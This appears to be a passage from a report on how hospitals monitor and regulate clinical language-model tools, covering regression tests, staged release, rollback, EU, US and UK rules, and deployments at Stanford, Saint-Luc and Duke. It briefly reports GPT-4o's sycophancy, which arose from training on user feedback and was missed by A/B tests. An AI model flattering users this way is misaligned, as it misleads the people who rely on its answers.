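A drafting tool could learn from the summaries doctors sign. Suppose doctors correct 120 of the month's 160 faulty drafts and sign the other 40 without noticing the errors. Training would treat those 40 as good examples. Because they contain the errors doctors find hardest to see, the tool would tend to keep making those errors even as its obvious mistakes became less frequent. Doctors would also make fewer edits, which would look like an improvement.

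Feedback buttons have a similar weakness, which contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect. It would be safer for the hospital to keep the tool fixed between updates, train only on drafts that clinicians have checked against the record, and test each update like any other correction.

### Regression testing

A regression test checks that a change has not broken cases the system used to handle correctly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a small, fixed set of cases covering the main tasks, past failures, privacy and bias. The test checks for new factual errors or weaker refusals and does not require identical wording. Old cases belong in the set even when the correction concerns new ones, because retraining on shifted data can change a model's performance on the original cases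 unpredictably, even if the right answers are the same, according to *TRACE* (2026).

Suppose the hospital has updated its document store and revised its instructions. Staff test the corrected version on 500 recent records they did not use to design it, because testing on the records they did use would make the correction look better than it is.

| | Corrected version: sound draft | Corrected version: faulty draft |
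|---|---|---|
| **Current version: sound draft** | 457 | 8 |
| **Current version: faulty draft** | 20 | 15 |

The correction fixes 20 cases and breaks 8, so the error rate falls from 7.0% to 4.6%. As with the provider's update, only the changed cases matter. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

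The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Two separate samples of 500 with the same error rates would give a $p$-value of about 0.10, so using the same records for both versions makes the test more sensitive.

The 8 new errors may still be a reason to block the release, because the calculation counts every error equally. The 20 corrected errors might all be omitted follow-up appointments, while the 8 new ones include a tenfold overdose. Six of the 8 might concern patients with kidney disease, in which case a correction that helps patients overall would widen a gap between groups. Doctors may also have learned where the current version tends to make errors, and be less likely to notice them in new places. If the 500 records are typical, the new errors would affect 64 patients a month who would otherwise have had a sound draft.

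The hospital should decide before the test which errors would block a release. It could require that the correction cause no new severe errors and no cluster of errors in any one group. Even if none of the 500 drafts contains a new severe error, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 24 drafts a month.

Some of the 28 changes may be random variation between runs. Cacioli checks for this with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed:

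$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of runs in which each version gets a case right, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the two Llama models, $S_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.085, so a drop from 9 right answers in ten runs to 7 counted as a reliable decline on that case. Running each Llama model only once per case missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Three runs per case would have been enough for good reliability.

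Typical cases alone make a weak test. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI repairs to programs that had stopped working properly after a software update. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding an unusual input let fewer through without blocking many correct ones, and it helped more than tests the model wrote for itself. Although discharge summaries differ from programs, the hospital's test set should also include unusual cases, such as very long records, missing results and patients whose treatment has just changed.

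### Silent running and staged release

A new version that passes the regression test can run silently beside the current one. Both versions draft a summary of every patient's record, but doctors see only the current version's draft. In two weeks the hospital would have about 2,000 pairs of drafts. Clinicians could review a random sample of these, plus any pair in which the drafts differ about a medicine. Running the new version silently can reveal slow responses, missing fields and kinds of patient that the test set left out. It can't show how doctors will react to the new drafts, such as whether they read shorter ones more carefully.

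For that, the hospital needs a staged release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. If the new version writes 5% of drafts, clinicians can review all 200 of them in a month. They should find about 9 faulty drafts if the error rate is 4.6%, and about 20 if it is 10%. This stage can therefore reveal a serious failure, but it will probably miss a rise of one or two percentage points in the error rate.

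How well a staged release works also depends on what the organisation measures. Before OpenAI launched its sycophantic update, it ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The results were favourable, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no mention of sycophancy. The hospital should base its decision on the errors clinicians find, not on which draft the doctors prefer.

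Staff also have to test the system that users will receive. When users reported problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's internal use and tests did not at first reproduce them. The Decoder reports that more Anthropic employees will now use the exact public version instead of internal test versions.

### When rollback fails

A rollback returns users to the previous version of the system. It works only if staff have saved that version completely, including the model's name, the instructions, the document store and the software settings. Restoring the old model but keeping the new instructions creates a combination that nobody has tested. Seth and colleagues' software stores each repaired model as a numbered package that staff can restore. It releases a repaired model only if the model passes set safety thresholds.

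If the provider has retired the old model, the hospital may have nothing to return to. It can prepare by testing a second model, perhaps from another provider, and keeping that model's baseline up to date. A change that needs a regulator's approval may also take longer to replace.

Rolling back can also restore outdated information. Suppose most of the 20 fixes in the regression test came from adding the new heart surgery guideline, and the 8 new errors came from the revised instructions. At the same rates, a full rollback would prevent new errors for 64 patients a month but bring back 160 faulty drafts, many with outdated stopping dates. The hospital would do better to keep the new guideline, restore only the old instructions, and rerun the regression test on that combination. Rollback also doesn't correct summaries that family doctors have already received, so staff need the log to find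 those patients and send corrections.

If no version is safe, the last resort is to work without the tool. That will be hard if clinicians have lost the skill. Kellogg and colleagues warn of this loss but give no measurements of how quickly it happens. Doctors who joined the hospital after launch may never have written a discharge summary from scratch.

Staffing may be as much of an obstacle to switching the tool off as skill. If the tool saves ten minutes on each summary, switching it off adds about 670 hours of work a month, and the hospital may have assigned that time to other duties. Regular practice without AI would not reveal a staff shortage. The hospital could test for one by switching the tool off on one ward for a day, counting the delays and having clinicians check the summaries written without it. If the ward can't cope, the hospital needs to plan which patients' summaries doctors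 would write first.

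## Who must monitor, and which changes need approval

So far the invented hospital has decided for itself what to monitor and when to release a correction. Whether it also has legal duties depends mainly on what the tool is for. In the EU, the US and the UK, software that counts as a medical device must meet strict rules. The EU has also passed rules for AI in public benefits, emergency services and the courts. A tool that only rewrites records may fall outside most of these rules.

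### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that software informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment is by default a class IIa device, which requires such an assessment. Simple devices that makers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside device law, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

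The same model can be a medical device in one tool and not in another. Khan and Saeed note that a general model used for administrative work may be subject only to transparency duties, but becomes a regulated device when it gives advice about a particular patient. The hospital's tool does administrative work when it summarises a record, but when it fills in a drug's missing stopping date, it supplies treatment information that no doctor entered. The EU's Court of Justice has held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

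Lawyers can read the device rules in two ways. If only the maker's stated purpose counts, companies can easily tell whether the rules cover their tools, but they could also avoid regulation by labelling a tool "advisory". Khan and Saeed would also consider whether the software foreseeably influences decisions about individual patients. On their reading, instructing the tool to leave the date blank would do more than a disclaimer to keep it outside device law.

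For public services, the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care | High-risk |
| A chatbot gives the handler facts to review, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| A tool summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, and the handler must review the relevant information | Exempt |
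| A tool transcribes and summarises an interview that the handler attended and can check | Exempt |
| A tool decides the order in which an emergency department sees patients | High-risk |
| A tool transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the category |

The exemptions for summaries depend on a person checking the output, so an agency that relies on an exemption should monitor both the tool and the checking. The classification rules are still unsettled. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and Khan and Saeed were still awaiting the final version in September.

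The European Commission's examples of high-risk tools in the courts include those that draft judgments. Recital 61 of the Act excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. The high-risk category covers tools for judges and dispute-resolution bodies, so a law firm's own research tool falls outside it, although lawyers' professional duties still apply.

### The maker's and deployer's duties in the EU

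Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. The Act calls this company the "provider", but "maker" is clearer here because another company often provides the model. A software firm that builds a clinical tool on someone else's model becomes the maker when it gives the model a medical purpose. A hospital that builds its own tool this way can also become the maker.

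The European Commission's current text of *Article 72* of the Act requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The maker must have a written monitoring plan, which it can combine with the plan that device law already requires. The article sets no sample size, error threshold or review interval. Lawmakers originally planned a mandatory standard template, but in July 2026 they replaced it with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

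Deployers supply much of the data. *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the maker and the national authority and stop using the system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for the hospital. If staff took eight months to notice the new heart surgery guideline, the logs for the first 400 affected patients could already have been deleted.

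When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must inform the maker immediately and then the authorities. *Article 73* gives the maker up to 15 days to report it, or 10 days if someone has died. The maker must also tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The maker should therefore save the faulty version before trying to correct it.

For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists such breaches as one kind of serious incident. Device law has separate rules for reporting injuries. Neither kind of report is likely to reveal a rise in the hospital's error rate from 4% to 7%, because no single faulty draft would show it.

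The EU also changed the rules on using sensitive data to check for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets deployers use data such as ethnicity for this purpose when no other data would do, but doesn't oblige them to check. They must not share the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect patients, but make it harder for hospitals to pool their reviews or track a gap between groups over several years.

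### The postponed dates

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply in practice. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are not in the postponed chapter, but they depend on its definition of "high-risk". In the meantime, existing device law applies, including its monitoring duties.

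The Commission may reduce the Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect. By August 2027 it must specify which requirements it will limit where product laws already provide equal protection.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities. The exemption gives makers a reason to leave an old model in place, even as its medical knowledge becomes outdated. A maker may also lose the exemption involuntarily if the model's provider retires the old version and the replacement counts as a significant change.

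### Systems that keep learning

A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements. Changes that the maker described in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a system can keep learning within limits set in advance. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that makers should plan for such changes in their risk management.

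Khan and Saeed point out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, and that device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". They would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the system's technical documents, even if the change is an improvement. For example, a retrained model that halved a tool's error rate would need a new assessment unless the maker had planned for the change.

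### Change control plans in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a device maker ask for approval of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The request is called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA formalised its approach in December 2024. Khan and Saeed describe three elements:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make.
2. It explains how it will carry out and test each one.
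3. It assesses how the changes could affect safety and effectiveness.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Any other change needs new clearance under the ordinary rules if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under joint principles from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, planned changes must also be clearly defined, verifiable and consistent with the device's original purpose.

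Suppose a company sells software that predicts sepsis in adults. Its plan might allow retraining every six months on recent records. The company could release the new version only if it still detected at least 85% of cases in a fixed test set and its detection rate did not fall by more than 3 percentage points for any patient group. The plan would not let the company extend the software to newborns, because that would change the software's purpose.

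These plans suit a model that the device maker trains itself. They are harder to apply to a provider's general model, because the maker can't describe an update that the provider hasn't announced. The maker can use a fixed version and write a plan for moving to the next one, with tests that the new version must pass. But the next version may differ in ways the maker did not foresee, and it is unclear how specific the FDA would expect the plan to be. If the provider changes the model without notice, the maker can't run the tests before the change affects patients.

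Plans are still uncommon. Khan and Saeed cite a study of AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, which found limited use of plans and wide differences in how much makers disclosed.

### Clinical tools outside US device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some health software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusions cover administrative software, some software for handling patient records, and certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. A decision-support tool qualifies for exclusion only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the tool. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, nor does a chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients.

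The law predates today's language models and does not mention drafting tools. A tool that only summarises a record for a doctor probably falls outside device law. A tool that suggests a stopping date might also fall outside it if the tool shows the doctor the guideline it used. The case for excluding the tool is weaker if the date comes from the model's weights, because the doctor can't see the basis for it.

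If medical device law doesn't cover a tool, its maker doesn't need the FDA's approval to change it and has no duty under that law to monitor it. The hospital's own plan may then be the only safeguard.

### The FDA's work with ECRI

Approval before sale doesn't show how a device performs in use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, November 2026) reported that ECRI, a nonprofit, had won an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. The details come from ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, who said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value.

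ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI, and has begun to receive reports. These reports could reveal sudden failures, and repeated measurement could reveal gradual ones. The project concerns devices, so its results may not cover drafting tools like the hospital's.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI has read, but a clinician who only glances at the image may miss the AI's mistakes. He urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to stop a device. The invented hospital has given that authority to its medical director, but it should also decide who can return the tool to use.

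### Monitoring rules in the UK

New monitoring regulations for medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They usually have 15 days to report, but less for deaths and serious threats to public health. Hospital staff can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

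The UK may treat the hospital's tool more strictly than the US does. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools says that using generative AI to summarise is likely to make a product a medical device. However, makers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, so an outside body has not always checked the software.

An expert group hosted by the MHRA published non-binding advice on drift in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026). The group regards drift as an expected part of a product's life. It recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients, and suggests that makers use this approach when writing change control plans.

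Rules on changing an AI system are not enough, as an example from breast cancer screening shows. After a software update to mammography equipment altered the images, the AI system used for screening recalled three times as many women for further tests. Nobody had changed the AI, so its maker had no update to submit for approval, and only monitoring could have revealed the problem.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026.

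### When the provider replaces the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital buys its drafting tool from a software company, and the model provider replaces the tool's underlying model. If the tool counts as a medical device, the software company is the manufacturer and has most of the duties.

| | EU, once the high-risk rules apply | US | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must know** | The maker needs to know of the change. The model's provider must give it technical information. | The maker needs to know, and should require notice by contract. | The same as in the US. |
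| **Who must test** | The maker retests the tool. The hospital monitors it in use. | The maker tests it, following its change plan if it has one. | The maker tests it and updates its safety evidence. |
| **Who must report harm** | The hospital reports serious incidents to the maker and authorities. The maker also reports to the authorities. | The maker and the hospital both report deaths and serious injuries. | The maker must report serious incidents. Hospital staff can report too. |
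| **Who must approve** | An outside body reassesses a substantial change that the maker did not plan for. | The FDA clears a significant change outside an authorised plan. | An outside body reviews significant changes to higher-risk devices. |

Khan and Saeed work through a similar case, in which a provider retrains the model behind a tool that ranks patients by urgency. The rankings shift although neither the tool's maker nor the hospital has changed anything. In their plan, the maker would compare the tool with its baseline, both overall and for different patient groups, and rerun the most dangerous cases. It would also inform hospitals, return to the last tested version and seek a new assessment.

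This response depends on the model provider's cooperation. Khan and Saeed warn that a maker may have no contractual means of getting the technical information it needs, especially from a provider outside the EU, and recommend making that information a condition of purchase. The maker should also negotiate advance notice of changes and continued access to the old version. The hospital needs similar promises from the maker, since it may otherwise be the last to hear of the change.

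If the tool isn't a medical device or listed as a high-risk use, no medical regulator in any of the three systems has to approve the new model, so the hospital must rely on its contract and its own regression tests.

### Advance approval and the cost of monitoring

Advance approval lets makers release improvements sooner, which matters when medical knowledge changes faster than regulators can review new applications. It also commits makers to a test before they know the result, so they can't later choose the test on which their update looks best.

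It is hard to decide how much a plan should allow, because a narrow plan may not cover the next useful update and a broad one could let a maker replace almost the whole system without review. The regulator approves the tests before anyone has run them, so someone still has to check that the maker ran them properly and that the new version works in hospitals.

Harvey argues that moving oversight into real-world use will benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it. There are reasons to doubt both. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because member states were late in setting up the authorities to enforce them. The Act's articles on monitoring provide no money for work such as the 50 hours a month that the invented hospital's clinicians spend on reviews.

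Makers also have a financial reason not to monitor their products too closely, because finding a fault can lead to reports, retesting and a suspended product. A monitoring plan with very few reviews might satisfy a regulator that checks only whether a plan exists. Regulators could discourage such thin monitoring by asking how many outputs qualified people reviewed, what those reviewers found and how large a decline in performance had to be before the maker could detect it.

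## Monitoring clinical language models in hospitals

The invented hospital's tool does one job, so its clinicians can agree in advance what a good draft contains. Stanford Medicine in California has a harder task, because clinicians can ask its system, ChatEHR, almost anything about a patient. ChatEHR gives a language model the patient's electronic health record (EHR), which may span many years, and the model answers from it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff built the system and how they check it.

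### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's framework, which divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means the software runs and receives the data it should. Performance means outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes, and impact means the system still benefits clinicians and patients. Under the framework, each monitoring plan should name the measures, the review dates, the person who must act and the action to take, so that the results lead to decisions to update, modify or retire a system.

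ChatEHR has two parts that need different checks. One is a set of seven automations that apply fixed instructions to fixed kinds of data, for example to find inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. The other is a chat window inside the patient's record.

| | Automations | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Errors, delays, records processed, fresh copies of old test records | Errors, response times, numbers of users and sessions |
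| Performance | Reference sets, clinicians' agreement with outputs | Common tasks, users' ratings, checks of summaries |
| Impact | Whether staff act on an output, time saved, cost | Estimated time saved, cost |

Each automation has its own reference set. Whenever a provider updates or retires the model, staff rerun the automation on this set and use the scores to decide whether to switch to another model. They also periodically re-extract some of the set's patient records and compare them with the original copies. If the new copies lack medication orders, for example, staff know the fault is in the data, not the model.

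The hospital then adds clinicians' judgments of live outputs to the reference set to keep it current. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions and 77.9% of those from a tool that finds surgical patients who may need a medical specialist. But these figures cover only the patients the tools flagged. Suppose the hospice tool screens 600 patients and flags 30, and clinicians agree with 24 of those suggestions. If 2% of the other 570 patients are also suitable, the tool has missed about 11 people, none of whom would appear in the feedback. A hospital can find these patients only by reviewing a sample of those the tool did not flag.

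A good agreement rate also depends on the tool's purpose. Stanford's target is only 10% for its tool that looks for surgical infections, because staff would rather check many false alarms than miss an infection.

Stanford measures impact by tracking what happens to patients after clinicians confirm them as suitable. Half of the confirmed surgical patients were seen by the specialist service, and 20% of the confirmed hospice patients were referred to inpatient hospice care. A low figure does not necessarily mean the tool is wrong, since patients may decline or there may be nowhere to send them.

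### Why benchmarks were not enough for open chat

Stanford chose ChatEHR's models partly from their results on MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks (standard tests) with a catalogue of 121 medical tasks. Stanford could not build a reference set for the chat window as it could for an automation, because nobody knew what users would ask. Once the system was running, software sorted users' questions into 849 groups. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM.

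The team therefore first uses the logs to find common tasks, then designs checks for them. When requests were sorted by medical task, clinicians agreed with the assigned task only 73.5% of the time. Still, the sorting showed that about 30% of requests were for summaries, which made these the obvious place to start.

Users can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only about 5% of them do. When users told ChatEHR to summarise a patient's history, 67.3% of ratings were positive, compared with 77.3% when they phrased the same request as a question. A change in phrasing could therefore change the average rating even if the system stayed the same.

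### Checking summaries against the record

To check summaries without asking clinicians to reread whole records, Stanford adapted a method called VeriFact:

1. Software cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters.
2. For each passage of the summary, it finds up to 200 passages of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether those passages support every clinically relevant fact, and briefly explains any failure.
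4. The judge then sorts the unsupported claims into hallucinations, for which the record offers no support, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

A summary contains a hallucination if it mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the record, and an inaccuracy if it gives a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
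| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

In the first three months after launch, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. The error analysis counts 16,427 conversations and 23,633 answers over roughly the same period, and Shah and colleagues don't explain the difference. Quality seemed to improve slightly as the system reached more people. This could be due to chance, since they give no confidence intervals, or to different requests. Common errors included putting events in the wrong order, confusing numbers and attributing actions to the wrong person.

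These error rates depend on the judge. If the search fails to find the relevant passage of the record, the judge may count a true statement as a hallucination. If one passage of a summary contains several errors, a brief explanation may leave some out. The paper doesn't report how often clinicians agreed with the judge's findings, so the rates are more useful for comparing one month with another than as exact counts, and that comparison works only if the judge stays the same.

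### Errors the check cannot find

The method starts from what a summary contains, so it can't detect what is missing. A summary that leaves out a serious allergy could get a perfect score.

Omissions may be a larger problem than unsupported claims. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of 50 questions, the patients' records supported 99.2% of the facts the models stated.

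In one case, a patient arrived with stomach pain. Gemini 2.5 Pro described attacks of pancreatitis in 2020 and 2022 but left out two more recent admissions, when a blood test for the condition was normal. Every statement was true, but the answer could have pointed the doctor towards the wrong diagnosis. Models omitted more when an answer drew on several hospital visits.

The 78% probably understates the models' performance, because doctors can disagree about what an answer should include. When the researchers accepted several valid answers to each question, the average share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers also weighted every fact equally, so omitting an allergy lowered the score as much as omitting a date.

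The study also offers a way to keep a reference set current. A language model writes questions and answers from old notes, and physicians check a large batch once to validate the method. The hospital can then generate new questions from recent patients without another physician review. Cahoon and colleagues did this with admissions from 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. A small open-weight model found 70% of the facts on the new questions, compared with 73% on the original ones.

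They consider the two sets similar in difficulty. But a hospital that switched sets between two tests could mistake the 3-point difference for a decline in its model's performance. It should run the old and new sets side by side at least once.

### What Stanford's results leave unknown about harm

About 30% of ChatEHR's 23,633 answers, or roughly 7,100, were summaries. At an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, they would have contained about 16,500 such claims in twelve weeks. The number that could have seriously harmed a patient would be about 165 if the rate were 1%, or 17 if it were 0.1%, and the published results don't show which rate is closer. Stanford's judge graded the worst harm each summary could cause, on a scale from none to death, but the paper doesn't report the grades.

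Even with grades of possible harm, Stanford would not know what happened to patients. It would also need to know whether the clinician noticed the error, copied it into a note or acted on it. A practical first step would be to trace a random sample of serious errors through the patients' later notes and prescriptions.

The benefits are also uncertain. Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves about $2.2 million worth of time a year, but they assume that each question saves ten minutes and did not measure the time saved.

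Use has grown considerably since these checks. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026. An error rate from late 2025 may not describe the system now in use.

### Ratings fell after the pilot in Brussels

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a similar chat tool on its own servers. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the tool to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it but gave only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers.

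Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, suggest that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching. The share of positive ratings fell from 53% to 47%, but the pilot had so few ratings that this difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital therefore can't tell from its ratings whether answers got better or worse.

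Individual comments can still help staff find faults. During the pilot, one doctor complained that the tool seemed unable to access pathology reports, and staff traced the problem to the way the hospital's software indexed the reports. Griot and colleagues recommend measuring quality by randomly sampling conversations and automatically detecting unsafe answers.

Some groups of staff are also much more likely to give feedback than others. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,729 exchanges with a chat system at an academic medical centre, of which users had rated 1,196 (1.6%). Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses were much more likely to rate it. If the system began to fail on residents' questions, the average rating might hardly change.

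The researchers used the ratings to predict, before the model answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, the method identified the rejected one about 72% of the time. It worked better when it used the user's profession and department as well as the question. A hospital could use such predictions to choose extra answers for expert review. But experts would still need to review a random sample, because users may reject a correct answer for its style and accept a wrong one that sounds plausible.

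Saint-Luc has a sensible procedure for new models. Staff first test a model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own tasks, then give it to a small group of experienced clinicians for a fixed period. The hospital releases the model to everyone only if these clinicians approve.

### Faults found during expansion at Duke

Duke Health in North Carolina has stronger evidence on the quality of its tool, Scout, which links every claim in an answer to its source in the record. In a randomised trial in seven specialties, clinicians completed tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, and their accuracy was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found no invented ones, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

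The trial ended in December 2025. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts the following July, after fixing two faults described in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). One was that Scout, when drafting discharge summaries, sometimes misread a written description of a drug's dose and added up the amounts incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes noticed the mistake. Duke instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first for the discharge task and later for all users.

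The other fault was in the software around the model. The part that searches the record could fail midway, leaving Scout with no evidence when it wrote its answer. An existing check ran too early to catch this, so Duke moved it to just before the final answer. Two regression tests now confirm before every release that Scout can't answer without evidence.

Users can save a prompt and share it with colleagues. Duke asks for more evidence as more people use it:

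| Number of users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 patients' cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, with safety checked as well |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automatic fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an LLM judge |

This concentrates effort where a fault would affect the most patients, but the early tests are weak. If each case either passes or fails, a prompt that fails 20% of cases would still pass all five test cases about a third of the time. Even after 30 runs without an error, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

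Most requests also bypass these stages. Saved prompts accounted for 19% of the 80,465 tasks that users gave Scout in eleven months, and Duke had approved two of the 752 saved prompts for general use. For requests that bypass the stages, safety depends largely on the clinician who reads the answer.

None of the three hospitals has shown whether its tool makes patients healthier or less safe. Saint-Luc collected no patient outcomes, Duke did not assess them during its expansion, and Stanford excluded the value to patients from its estimates. A hospital that introduces a tool ward by ward could compare medication errors or readmissions between wards that have it and wards that don't yet. The comparison would probably need many wards, because serious harm is rare and other changes in care affect the same outcomes.

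### Hazards particular to medicine

Most of the evidence that revised guidelines cause errors comes from the tests of medical knowledge described earlier, not from these deployments. Stanford reduces this risk in chat by instructing the model to answer only from the patient's notes. The risk is higher when an automation's instructions include eligibility rules for a service, because staff must update both the instructions and the reference answers when the rules change.

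There is better evidence that changes in the record cause problems. Missing and late data accounted for much of the decline in the study of four older clinical systems, and an indexing fault caused Saint-Luc's tool to miss pathology reports. Stanford's practice of re-extracting old records should reveal some of these faults, but it would miss a new template that applies only to new patients. A hospital should therefore also inspect a few recent records after each change.

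Deployers can create a similar problem themselves when they try to save money. Duke removed the option to search a patient's entire history with one click because such a search typically cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but if they don't, Scout may miss an old diagnosis that matters. Duke has not reported whether omissions increased.

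There is little evidence on new patient populations. Cahoon and colleagues tested later admissions, but only at the same institution and only for adults with at least 100 earlier notes. Their results may not hold for children, people with short records or patients at other hospitals. Shah and colleagues recommend tracking performance across patient groups but report no such results for ChatEHR.

Clinicians may also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Shah and colleagues warn of this and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents, but they have no data on whether checking has declined. This measure is easy to collect where answers contain links, as Scout's do, but harder to interpret, because a doctor who opens fewer links may have become careless or may have learned which claims need checking. A hospital could test doctors' checking more directly by planting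 a few errors in drafts about fictional patients, giving doctors the drafts, and repeating the exercise every six months.

The least visible hazard is that AI-written notes become part of the record the tool later draws on. If doctors at the hypothetical hospital in the earlier example sign 40 faulty summaries a month, the record will contain 480 of them after a year. If a fifth of those patients return once, the tool will write about 96 new drafts from records that include its own earlier mistakes. A claim-by-claim check would not flag a repeated mistake, because the record now appears to support it, and a link to the source would lead the doctor to a signed note containing the same mistake.

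Staff use these tools to write notes. Note writing made up 21% of conversations at Saint-Luc, and 14.5% of Scout's tasks were requests for a clinical document or note. But none of the three hospitals has measured how often an AI error passes from one note to the next. Doctors already copy old text into new notes, and Cahoon and colleagues found cases where this repetition made the relevant facts harder for a model to find. Hospitals could limit the spread of errors by labelling AI-written text in the record and checking important claims against original sources, such as prescriptions and laboratory results.

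### How much monitoring hospitals do

Published evidence on monitoring in daily use is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after development. Few followed a system in live use, and those that did were mostly about radiology and came from high-income countries. The search covered only peer-reviewed work, so it would have missed preprints and hospitals' own reports.

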